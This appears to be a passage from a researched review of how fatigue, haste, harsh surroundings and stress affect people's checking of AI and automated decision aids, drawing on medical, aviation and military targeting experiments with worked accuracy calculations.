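| Huang and colleagues | 39.4% | 40.9% | 49.9% | 39.9% |

In Wuhan, unaided doctors found far fewer adenomas late in a session, while the detection rate of doctors using AI stayed about the same. (The paper's abstract reverses the unaided result, reporting the higher rate for late sessions.) In Montreal, unaided doctors' detection rate stayed about the same, and the benefit of AI disappeared later in the day. Huang and colleagues suspect alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to a system that keeps interrupting them.

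The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lu and colleagues pooled three kinds of help: a polyp detector, a monitor that warned doctors when they were withdrawing the camera too fast or had missed a stretch of bowel, and the two together. Detection also declined late in the group with only the polyp detector, though that could be due to chance. The pooled results stayed steady because of the groups with the monitor. The pooled aids multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 1.6 early and 3.8 late, a difference that chance would seldom produce (p about 0.02). The polyp detector alone multiplied them by 1.5 and 2.8 (p about 0.3). The Wuhan data therefore provide stronger support for a system that stops tired doctors from rushing than for one that points out polyps.

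The Montreal result is also uncertain. The aid's advantage shrank by 11.5 percentage points between early and late procedures, but the reported figures imply a 95% interval of about −1 to 24. In a third trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, the gain from computer detection was larger after noon (15.6%) than before (11.0%). Not every trial finds a benefit from computer detection. Maas, in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, reports no significant difference in adenoma detection among 497 patients.

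Comparisons like these can show whether an aid helped at a given hour if patients were randomly assigned to receive it, as they were in Wuhan. They are much weaker evidence about fatigue. Patients were not randomly assigned to an hour, and in Wuhan more of the late patients had come for diagnosis and fewer for routine screening. Lu and colleagues adjusted for that, but nobody measured how tired the doctors were, and a doctor who is running late may be hurried rather than tired. Even without an aid, detection does not reliably fall later in the day. *Proximal Sessile Serrated Adenomas Are More Prevalent in Caucasians* cites a study of more than 100,000 colonoscopies in which doctors were more likely to find advanced growths in the afternoon. The detection rate also includes only what doctors find, so it can't show whether a doctor missed a growth by ignoring a correct alert or because the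 system never gave one.

The evidence on radiologists is also mixed. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment by Krupinski and colleagues in which radiologists read 60 bone examinations at the start and end of a working day. They detected fewer fractures at the end of the day, and trainees' performance fell more than their seniors'. The differences in routine work are small. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* gives major disagreement rates of 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and CT scans, and 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight for MRI and scans of blood vessels. It also cites research in which errors peaked 10 to 12 hours into a shift. These figures describe how fatigue affects radiologists' own reading but don't show whether an aid would help.

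### Rest rules and aids that respond to alertness

Some evidence supports shorter shifts. Lu and colleagues cite three colonoscopy studies in which detection did not decline over the day. One hospital used three-hour shifts, another allowed 45 minutes for each procedure, and a third limited doctors to six patients in four hours. The studies compared existing schedules, so the hospitals may have differed in other ways. The lighter schedules also reduced haste as well as fatigue.

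Emergency radiologists at one hospital work no more than 12 hours at a stretch, with 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 after it. According to *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, their reports needed no more correction at night than by day. But they also handled fewer cases at night, about 20 an hour compared with 26, and this lighter workload could explain the result even if the rest rules had no effect.

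Randomised tests are rare. The largest one that *Fatigue in radiology* describes changed the order in which readers viewed screening mammograms, and the change did not help.

An aid could instead monitor people for signs of fatigue and do more of the work when they appear. The idea is old, but the evidence for it is thin. In *Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance during a Change Signal Task*, Honn, Morris and colleagues (2023) tested a task that adjusted automatically while people went 62 hours without sleep, and noted that nobody knew whether such adjustments protect against sleep loss. Participants responded to arrows, which is much simpler than weighing a machine's advice. Such an aid would also need a reliable warning sign. The research that *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* builds on offers a start, since it found that some measures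 of an operator's state predicted how quickly the person would step in when automation failed.

Reichenbach and colleagues observed that giving a tired person more automation also has a drawback. Students whose aid carried out the repairs dealt with faults as fast at night as by day. When the experimenters then took the aid away, those students had more trouble going back to manual work at night than by day. Students whose aid had only named the fault did not show this difference. An aid that takes on more work whenever alertness drops would therefore leave its operator least prepared to take over when doing so is already hardest.

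## When the surroundings deteriorate and the aid gets worse too

In most of the experiments on haste, stress and fatigue, the aid worked as well as before while the person did worse. Bad surroundings can weaken both. Smoke hides a vehicle from the gunner and from the camera that feeds the aid. Jamming puts false tracks on the air-defence operator's screen and into the software that labels them. When an enemy changes tactics, the crew's experience and the aid's training data go out of date. Stale data, an issue in the strike on Minab in Iran, can also mislead both the person and the aid. The aid may therefore make more mistakes when the person is least able to notice them.

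### How lower reliability raises the cost of haste

The team-accuracy formula can be rearranged as

team accuracy = d + r × (a − d)

The gap between a and d is therefore what the team loses when reliability falls. The invented operator had an a of 0.95 and a d of 0.50 when unhurried, and 0.98 and 0.20 when hurried. Each percentage point of lost reliability costs the unhurried operator 0.45 points of accuracy and the hurried one 0.78. Suppose jamming lowers the aid's reliability from 90% to 70%:

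| Invented example | Reliability 90% | Reliability 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unhurried | 90.5% | 81.5% |
| Accuracy, hurried | 90.2% | 74.6% |
| Wrong labels accepted per 1,000 tracks, unhurried | 50 | 150 |
| Wrong labels accepted per 1,000 tracks, hurried | 80 | 240 |
| All labels rejected per 1,000 tracks, unhurried | 95 | 185 |
| All labels rejected per 1,000 tracks, hurried | 38 | 74 |

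Haste alone lowers the operator's score by 0.3 points and jamming alone by 9, but together they lower it by 15.9. A trial in good conditions would not reveal this. With an aid more than 91% reliable, the hurried operator would even score slightly better than the unhurried one.

The last two rows show why the decline is hard to notice. The hurried operator rejects fewer labels from the 70% reliable aid than the unhurried operator does from the 90% reliable one. Over 50 tracks, the hurried operator's rejections would rise from about two to about four, which anyone might attribute to chance.

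### Errors with a common cause

That calculation assumes that jamming does not change the rate at which the operator catches errors, which is optimistic. Suppose 80% of tracks are clear and 20% are jammed. On clear tracks, the aid is right 97.5% of the time and the operator, judging alone, 87.5%. On jammed tracks, the aid is right 60% of the time, while the operator can only guess and is right 50% of the time. Overall, the aid is right 90% of the time and the operator 80%.

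If their mistakes were unrelated, the operator would be right on 80% of the tracks that the aid got wrong. But eight in ten of the aid's errors are on jammed tracks, so the actual figure is

d = 0.2 × 87.5% + 0.8 × 50% = 57.5%

Testers who measured the aid and the operator separately would get 90% and 80%, and could easily expect a much better safety check than they have. Even the 57.5% figure assumes that the label doesn't influence the operator, but an operator who can hardly see the track has good reason to rely on the label.

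### Pilots in icing conditions

Aircraft icing is a real example of conditions that can impair both the pilot and the aid. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, describe an aid that works out from an aircraft's behaviour how badly ice is affecting it. In their survey of regional airline pilots, 93% said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, although pilots can't always see the tail, especially at night. Only 386 pilots replied to 6,407 questionnaires, so the percentage is approximate. Turbulence limits how accurately the aid can estimate the effects of ice, although in steady flight the shaking also gives the aid movements to measure.

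In computer simulations, the aid's error exceeded 1% of its severity scale at only 0.31% of the moments tested. But Bragg and colleagues attribute this accuracy mainly to their accurate model of the forces on the control surfaces, which might not be available in real flight. An aid's reliability in a clean simulation is therefore a poor guide to its reliability in rough conditions.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision-Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested what happens when such an aid is wrong. Each of 27 commercial pilots flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with none. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. The displays were right 70% of the time. Mistaking one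 kind of ice for the other is dangerous because a pilot lowers the nose to recover from a stalled wing but raises it to recover from a stalled tail.

Right information from either display helped pilots handle the ice, but wrong information left them worse off than pilots with no aid. According to Bragg and colleagues, whose team included Sarter, pilots stalled 30% of the time without the aid, 18% with right information and 89% with wrong information. If those rates held across all the approaches, the aid's overall stall rate would be

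0.70 × 18% + 0.30 × 89% = 39%

which is worse than having no aid. The aid would have needed to be right about 83% of the time to break even. This is a rough estimate, since 89% is eight in nine and may come from a small number of approaches.

Wrong information did the most harm on command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. The second finding matters when conditions and the aid get worse together, because a pilot who has never met a kind of ice knows little that would help in checking the aid. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues make an exception for emergencies such as a stall, when a pilot may have to act at once and a command saves time. However, an emergency in bad weather also makes wrong commands more likely.

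The experiment shows how much harm wrong advice can do to pilots who are already struggling. The experimenters chose when the aid would be wrong, but in flight that would depend on the weather, so the experiment can't show how often pilot and aid would fail together.

### Recommendations and plain information

The difference between status and command displays also appears in simulated combat. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which people identified the most dangerous enemy unit on a map and chose a friendly unit to attack it. One aid listed the possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units. The other three recommended pairings. One ranked them all, one gave the top three and one gave only the best. The aids were right either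 80% or 60% of the time.

When the aids were right, recommendations improved accuracy more than plain information did, and recommending only the best choice helped most. Recommendations also made decisions faster. When the aids were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation but not with plain information. It fell even when the recommendation was a ranked list that left every option on the screen. An earlier air-defence experiment by Crocoll and Coury also found that wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information about a target's status.

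Wrong recommendations did more harm when they came from the 80% reliable aid than from the 60% reliable one. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo attribute this to over-reliance, in which people who rarely see errors stop looking for them. If so, the most dangerous time may be soon after the surroundings deteriorate, when the aid has begun to make frequent errors but the crew still relies on it as if errors were rare.

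The advice to give people only plain information has limits, because it assumes they can still interpret it, and smoke or jamming may have corrupted that information too. Designers also have reasons to automate more. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo give the example of THAAD, a US system for shooting down ballistic missiles. It automates the gathering and analysis of data and much of the choice of action, but leaves the final step under human control.

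Onnasch and colleagues (2014) looked for the same trade-off across 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. An aid counted as more automated if it did more of the work at any stage or took over later stages, such as choosing an action. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if more automation always goes with better results, −1 if it always goes with worse results and 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

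| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation thus tended to help in routine use and to hurt when the automation failed. This trade-off looked much stronger in the six experiments that compared aids that only inform with aids that also choose an action, with averages of +0.68 for routine use and −0.90 for failures. But only two of those six experiments measured performance after a failure, and both came from the laboratory of two of the meta-analysts. One was the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues on students who had stayed up all night. The evidence that the trade-off becomes much stronger once an aid also chooses an action is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the general trade-off.

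"Breakdown" in the second row means that the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand, as they would if jamming silenced an aid. Accepting wrong advice from an aid that is still running is a different failure, which the meta-analysis counted in the third row as a sign of poor awareness. Tau uses only rankings, so these figures don't show how large the gains and losses were.

Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis chose its experiments by reasonable criteria, but doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a complex workplace. They argue that complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones, and that nobody can deduce their behaviour from their parts. The objection applies especially to deteriorating surroundings, where several things go wrong at once. It is a reason to test whole crews in realistic conditions before trusting any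 of these averages, but not a reason to expect that a crew would find the aid's errors easier to catch.

### Whether people notice that the aid has got worse

People can adapt when an aid gets worse, as they did in Holland and colleagues' colour-identification experiment. But only the aid got worse in that experiment. When the surroundings deteriorate too, they may hide the evidence people need to notice the aid's errors.

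The same limitation applies to the uninhabited-vehicle experiment by Gegoff and colleagues. The aid's errors came from the surroundings, when it overlooked conditions such as a thunderstorm on a vehicle's route or miscalculated their effect. Participants could find the mistake because their own map showed the storm correctly. They also got feedback after every mission, and the experimenters had told them whether the aid was "highly reliable" or "only reasonably reliable". A crew whose map and aid both draw on the same failing sensor would have none of these advantages.

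People caught only some of the aid's errors. When the aid displayed its reasoning more fully, the share of correct plans that people accepted while also correctly judging whether the aid's information was accurate rose from 88% to 94%. People also no longer tended to reject good advice from the less reliable aid, but they did not get better at rejecting wrong plans. A clearer explanation may therefore stop a crew from giving up on an aid that has become less reliable but is still useful, without protecting the crew from the aid's mistakes.

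When reliability changes from one case to the next, people may be unable to keep track of it. In the shape-sorting experiments by Zhang and colleagues, students had an aid that was right 82% of the time, one that was right 50% of the time, or no aid. When the experimenters mixed aids of different reliability in random order, performance depended less on the aid's overall reliability and more on whether each suggestion was right. Patchy smoke or intermittent jamming could produce a similar mixture.

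Zhang and colleagues also excluded four of their 36 participants from the first experiment's analysis because they were right less than half the time on difficult shapes when the better aid gave a wrong answer. The researchers took this as a sign of inattention, but these participants may have followed a usually reliable aid because they couldn't see the answer for themselves. Bad surroundings would make that failure more common, so excluding these people probably makes the risk look smaller.

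People's tendency to give aids too little weight offers some accidental protection when an aid gets worse. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved people's ability to tell signals from noise, but by less than they could have, because people gave them too little weight. A 60% reliable aid brought no improvement, but people came closer to the ideal strategy with it because it deserved little weight.

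Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis by Wickens and Dixon that found an aid may be worse than none if its reliability is below 70–75%. No single threshold can suit every case, because it depends on how well people would do alone and how badly wrong advice misleads them. The icing pilots would have needed an aid with about 83% reliability. The invented operator, who scores 80% alone when unhurried, would break even with an aid that is 67% reliable. When hurried, the operator scores 65% alone and would break even at 58%. If smoke also lowered the operator's unaided score, the threshold would fall further, so an aid that has become much worse can still be worth keeping. A crew can't work out during an attack whether to keep using its aid, so someone would have to test both the crew and the aid in smoke beforehand.

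### Heat and cold

Researchers have rarely tested people using an aid in harsh surroundings. Research on heat, cold and noise mostly measures how people do on mental tests without an aid. The clearest exception is icing. After Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, *Piloted Simulation to Evaluate the Utility of a Real Time Envelope Protection System* compared two groups of pilots, 29 in all, in the same icing emergency. One group had live warnings about safe flying limits and the other did not.

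Hancock, Ross and Szalma (2007), in *A Meta-Analysis of Performance Response Under Thermal Stressors*, pooled 528 results from 49 publications and found that heat and cold substantially impair performance, by similar amounts. Thinking suffered least of the abilities Hancock and colleagues compared. Two other meta-analyses put figures on the loss in mental tasks:

| Meta-analysis | Conditions | Average loss of performance |
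|---|---|---|
| *Effects of hot and cold temperature exposure on performance* (2002) | 32.2°C or more, on an index that includes humidity and radiant heat | 14.9% |
| The same | 10°C or less | 13.9% |
| *Correlation of ambient air temperature and cognitive performance* | Air about 10°C warmer than the comparison | 5.4% |
| The same | Air about 27°C warmer than the comparison | 8.0% |

The figures differ partly because the two analyses define heat differently, but both losses are modest compared with the effect a failing aid can have. If heat cut the unhurried operator's error-catching rate by 15%, from 50% to 42.5%, accuracy with the 70% reliable aid would fall by about two percentage points. The drop in the aid's reliability from 90% to 70% had already lowered accuracy by nine points. This comparison is only illustrative, since nobody knows whether error-catching declines at the same rate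 as scores on mental tests.

Body temperature may affect thinking more than air temperature does. According to the review *Shifting focus*, thinking can improve as core temperature rises to about 38.5°C and gets worse above about 39°C, with performance on complex tasks declining first. Checking an aid's advice against several sources is a complex task, so people might get worse at it before they get worse at simpler tasks, such as pressing a button to accept the advice. The pattern could also help explain the mixed results from firefighters, who may work in surroundings above 200°C. Of the seven studies summarised in *Do extreme temperatures affect cognition?*, three found that thinking got worse after exercises in the heat, two found that it improved and two found no effect.

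People may at least know that heat is affecting them. In the randomised trial *A Comprehensive Assessment of Physiological and Neural Changes Underlying Cognitive Performance*, two hours of heat raised psychological distress by 27% but slowed answers by only 3% on the Stroop test, in which people must ignore a distracting word. The sleepless students in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment seem to have checked their aid more because they knew they were tired. Hot operators might do the same, or they might accept the aid's advice so that they can finish sooner. An inexpensive experiment with an aid in a hot room could show which they do.

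### Noise, interruptions and broken communications

On average, noise has a small to moderate negative effect on performance. Szalma and Hancock (2011) combined 797 results from 242 studies and found an overall effect of about −0.3 standard deviations, slightly larger than the average effect of acute stress on working memory. Speech was more disruptive than other sounds, so an operations room full of radio chatter is probably a worse place to check an aid's advice than one with a loud but steady fan.

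Interruptions of only a few seconds can do harm. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) interrupted people with a typing task as they repeated a series of steps. Interruptions of about 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people did the wrong step afterwards, and interruptions of about 4.4 seconds tripled it. An operator partway through checking a track's altitude, speed and route could skip a check in the same way. Westbrook and colleagues (2010) watched nurses giving medicines in two Australian hospitals and found that each interruption was associated with about 12% more procedural failures and 13% more clinical errors. Busy wards may cause both the interruptions and the errors, so the laboratory result is better evidence that interruptions cause errors. In bad surroundings, the aid may add to the problem by raising more false alarms.

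There is less evidence on broken communications, and much of it concerns delays rather than a complete loss of contact. Kintz and colleagues (2016) imposed a 50-second delay in each direction on some of the conversations between three astronauts on the International Space Station and 18 people supporting them on the ground. Communication got worse, and the participants reported more stress and frustration. The study included few astronauts and relied on participants' ratings of themselves, so it is weak evidence about the accuracy of decisions, and it did not test a decision aid.

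Delayed data can make a cockpit weather display show a storm in the wrong place when the pilot is in cloud and can't see it. Many pilots see a storm map that a computer assembles from several ground radars, with a label giving the map's age. In 2012 the US National Transportation Safety Board warned that this age is counted from when the computer made the map, and that the oldest radar data in it can be 15 to 20 minutes older. A storm can move several miles in that time. The board described two fatal accidents in which pilots had such maps available.

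## Experiments with soldiers and cadets on targeting decisions

Most of the evidence on haste and stress comes from students and online volunteers. Soldiers might behave differently, and much of the writing on military AI assumes that they will approve whatever target a machine proposes. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, warn that decision aids could "constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement" in decisions that carry legal weight. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that writers have repeated the assumption of automatic approval so often that it may become conventional wisdom before anyone knows whether it is true.

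Several teams have tested soldiers and cadets, and most found less deference to AI than the warnings predict. However, few put participants under strain, and some of their measures could not have detected deference.

### Drone strikes with four seconds to decide

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to play drone operators. In each trial, participants learned about a possible target and the risks to allies, civilians and infrastructure, then chose whether to attack. An attack was clearly justified in a third of the trials and clearly wrong in another third. The rest were morally hard because an attack offered a military gain but would likely harm civilians. Participants had 15 seconds to decide in half the trials and 4 seconds in the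 other half. In some trials, an AI system recommended a choice after participants had reviewed the details.

Participants attacked in 96% of the cases that clearly favoured attacking, 2% of the cases that clearly favoured not attacking, and 60% of the hard cases. The paper reports no effect of the AI or the deadline on these rates.

That is weak evidence that participants ignored the AI. The attack rate had almost no room to change in the clear cases, and it is a poor measure of reliance in the hard ones. If the AI recommended attacking in 60% of the hard cases and holding fire in the rest, participants who always followed it would attack exactly as often as these participants did overall. The reported statistics also imply that the analysis of attacks covered only 28 of the 36 people. With 28 people tested under every condition, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about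 half a standard deviation or more.

After each decision, participants saw a picture of the outcome and rated how responsible they felt, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully). The average rating was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. It was 73.3 with the longer deadline and 70.8 with the shorter one. Both drops were statistically significant (p = 0.002 and p = 0.01) but small, at about 3% and 1% of the scale.

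Some ethicists worry about moral buffering, in which people take less care over a decision because they can share the blame with a machine. The Belgian participants felt slightly less responsible, but there is no evidence that they took less care. Salatino and colleagues interpret the lower ratings under the short deadline as support for the view that haste leads to over-reliance, although the experiment did not measure reliance.

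A follow-up preprint, *Split-Second Decisions*, gives a better test because some of the AI's recommendations were obviously wrong. Cadets and officers were more likely to make a wrong or morally questionable choice when the AI recommended it, which is direct evidence that military people sometimes defer to bad advice. The short deadline did not increase this effect. Participants again felt less responsible when the AI advised them, especially under the short deadline, but they seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI was wrong.

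The hard cases are less useful than the clear ones for scoring errors, because experts disagreed about them and they have no ground truth, though they may have a majority view. According to the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*, five officers reviewed 128 situations and rated 55 of them as morally demanding. Five other officers then said whether they would attack in each of the 55, and the team kept 15 situations in which at least one of them would. The officers chose to attack only 20% of the time.

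The 2025 experiment also used sets of 15 hard cases. If these were the same cases, its participants were three times as willing to attack as the officers who had vetted them. Salatino and colleagues did not report response times or measure stress, so it is unclear how much strain the 4-second limit caused.

### Trusting the aid or one's own eyes

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment with an aid that only labelled what was on the screen. The 81 trainee officers who took part in 2024 each played a gunner protecting comrades on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 filmed scenes of about 20 seconds each, aimed a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot if they positively identified hostile intent. In half of the scenes, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle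 or a camera, and in the other half, a person walked past with a gun or a phone. Some scenes had correct labels like those from object-recognition software, some had incorrect labels and some had none.

The labels did not detectably change how often participants decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants trusted their own eyes more than the labels, partly because the instructions had warned them that labels could be wrong.

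But the published figures suggest that participants' eyes often misled them. The paper gives coefficients from a statistical model of correct decisions. If this is the usual logistic model, then

share of correct decisions = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

For the sharper version of the cabin scenes, x is 0.84 + 1.72 when the person has a rifle and 0.84 − 1.72 when the person has a camera. The blurrier version has its own coefficients. Averaged over the different labels and clothing, the results are

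| Cabin scenes | Sharper video | Blurrier video |
|---|---|---|
| Person has a rifle, participant shoots | 93% | 82% |
| Person has a camera, participant holds fire | 29% | 14% |

Participants therefore seem to have shot most of the people who were holding a camera. When armed people are counted as the targets, the sharper scenes give a d′ of about 0.9 and a c of about −1.0, a strong bias towards shooting. The same method gives between 87% and 98% correct decisions in the scenes with a gun or a phone.

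Correct labels therefore had plenty of room to help in the cabin scenes, and the experiment could have missed a sizeable benefit. A rough calculation from the standard errors in the sharper version suggests that, compared with an incorrect label, a correct one could have done anything from almost halving the odds of a right decision to more than doubling them. Participants were also calm. The experimenters added no stressor, and Dobos and colleagues call for tests in more stressful simulations.

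Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, a US Army academy for future officers, with 702 members of the public. Each person judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft. Some features were partly or fully hidden. After their first answer, participants usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

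The public sample came from an earlier survey experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2023) with 9,000 adults in nine countries. For a fair comparison with the cadets, Kahn and colleagues used only people aged 25 or under who had attended university. Horowitz and Kahn had found that automation bias varied with people's knowledge of AI in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding.

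The main analysis covers the easier trials, in which people could check the advice themselves. Cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of the trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. About half of the advice was wrong, so these figures equal about 8% of the trials with wrong advice for cadets and about 18% for the public.

The West Point cadets may have resisted wrong advice more than the public simply because they were better at the task. In five practice trials, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. If first answers in the test were about as accurate, cadets abandoned roughly 10% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the public abandoned roughly 35%. This gap resembles the one in Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment, where people switched far more often when they had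 guessed than when they were sure.

Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a clear difference between the groups. But a score from five trials is a poor measure of skill. If everyone had guessed, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, and the public's scores had a standard deviation of 25, so the adjustment can't have removed much of the difference in skill.

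The paper also reports algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's, and concludes that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. These figures almost certainly include trials in which the person already agreed with the AI. The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, and the paper counts 229 of these as aversion because the cadet did not switch. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in nearly 90% of the trials where the AI was right, on a task where they had scored 77% in practice. In most of the 229 trials, the cadet must have had the right answer already.

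A more basic problem with looking for algorithm aversion in the Australian and American experiments is that the aid in both was right only about half the time, although participants did not know this. On a question with two possible answers, such an aid provides no information, so people lose nothing on average by ignoring it. The participants' behaviour therefore does not show whether they would also ignore a reliable aid.

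West Point cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch their decision when the experimenters described the source of the advice as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust. The response was sensible given what the cadets had been told, but the "extensively tested" source was no more accurate than the other one, so a reassuring description can influence cadets even when the aid's performance doesn't justify it.

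### Strikes proposed by an algorithm or an analyst

The largest military experiments found a preference for human advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, presents this research by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a close replica of a real AI targeting aid and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

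Participants considered proposed strikes based on intelligence from either the AI aid or human analysts. They were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human analysts, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. This gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but notes that a single study has clear limits.

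The experiments compare soldiers' trust in an algorithm with their trust in people, but soldiers may trust both too much. Suppose officers approve 90% of the strikes that analysts propose and 80% of those that an AI system proposes. They prefer the analysts, but they may still be approving most of the AI's bad strikes. To find out whether officers are deferring, researchers would have to include strikes that officers ought to reject and count how many they approve.

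The effect of extra detail is also hard to judge without such cases. If the detail made officers approve more of the AI's strikes, it helped only where those strikes were justified. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment with uninhabited vehicles, a fuller display made people accept more correct advice but hardly changed how much incorrect advice they rejected.

Other experiments give mixed support for the idea that military and intelligence professionals distrust algorithms. West Point cadets switched their answers about as often for the AI as for the human analyst. Hood (2023), in a study for the US National Intelligence University, found that self-described experts engaged reluctantly with more sophisticated algorithms, while self-described non-experts were more willing to accept an AI's recommendations. The Israeli participants may have been warier than the cadets because approving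 a strike that may kill civilians feels graver than identifying an aircraft in a survey. But the Israeli study's scenario was also hypothetical, and its abstract mentions no deadline or stressor.

Even if officers really were reluctant to approve each strike, they would not necessarily approve fewer strikes overall. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human team that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. Officers who approved only a tenth of the AI's targets would still approve about 1,800 a year.

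### AI-written battle plans

The US Air Force deliberately put people under pressure in its experiments with AI planning tools. In 2025 it held three exercises called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies wrote software to help battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons and sensors to tasks. In the second and third exercises, the software proposed plans, called courses of action, for tasks such as striking a target or moving aircraft from a damaged base.

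| Exercise | People alone | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans workable | Up to 90% faster, 97% of the best tool's plans workable |

The DASH-2 figures come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), which also reports that AI made decisions seven times faster in DASH-1 without adding mistakes. The DASH-3 figures come from the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

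Colonel John Ohlund, who led the exercises, explained the DASH-3 comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Participants had an hour to solve problems outside their normal training, while organisers pressed them for immediate decisions. They had read about 20 pages of briefing documents beforehand but often forgot or misremembered them. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

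The 48% figure therefore reflects unfamiliar work as well as pressure, and there was no calm group for comparison. The 97% figure came from the best of several tools, whose makers had converted all the briefing data into a form their software could use. The comparison shows that a well-prepared tool can beat people who are struggling, but not how much of their difficulty was due to strain.

DASH-2 shows why fast planning could make it harder for people to check the tools' recommendations. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that the tools' mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that the tools made errors about as often as people did. About 70% of one company's recommendations were workable.

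Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, which would have left an operator 0.6 seconds to check each one. The tools also ranked their solutions, so operators could concentrate on the top few, but they might then miss a better one that the software had ranked too low.

The published DASH results compare the quality of plans from people and machines, but don't include the error-catching rate, here the share of unworkable AI plans that operators rejected or fixed. Henley quotes an initially sceptical lieutenant who came to trust the tools more and described some of their plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Whether that trust is justified depends on how well operators can find and fix the other 20%, especially under pressure.

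The team-accuracy formula also implies that checking adds less to average accuracy as the tools improve. If 97% of a tool's plans are workable and an operator can only accept or reject each one, accepting every plan gives 97% accuracy. An operator who caught every bad plan would do worse than that by rejecting more than about 3% of the good ones.

The Air Force continued the series with an experiment in May 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions, but the analysis is still under way. At the next exercise, researchers collected data on operators' workload, according to *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026). These exercises could provide valuable evidence on judgement under strain if researchers also inserted known errors into the plans and recorded which ones operators caught.

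### Why soldiers may not simply defer

These experiments may have found so little deference because conditions were calm, but the evidence for this is mixed. Hurried civilians adopted more bad advice in the alien puzzles, but hurried Belgian cadets and officers followed obviously wrong advice no more than unhurried ones did. An obvious mistake takes little time to reject, so haste might matter more when mistakes are subtle. The West Point cadets also worked to a short deadline and seldom followed wrong advice, but there was no unhurried group to compare them with. These experiments also don't show how frightened soldiers treat advice.

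People may also take more care because they know researchers are watching. A reader of Schneier's post made this objection to *Black Box Warfare*, citing reports that operators in Gaza approved targets in as little as 20 seconds. Being watched could make soldiers reject more advice than usual. But it explains less well why extra detail closed the gap between the AI and the human analysts, since participants who wanted to look sceptical of AI could have stayed sceptical despite the detail.

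Whether people could see the evidence for themselves probably explains more. The Australian trainees could see the rifle or camera, and the West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. Kahn and colleagues left the harder trials out of their main analysis because a feature was completely hidden, so people could not check the advice. Those trials may be closer to real targeting, where an aid can draw on far more intelligence than an operator could read. But the cabin scenes show that people can see the evidence and still judge badly, and seeing it may make them confident enough to ignore an aid even when they are wrong.

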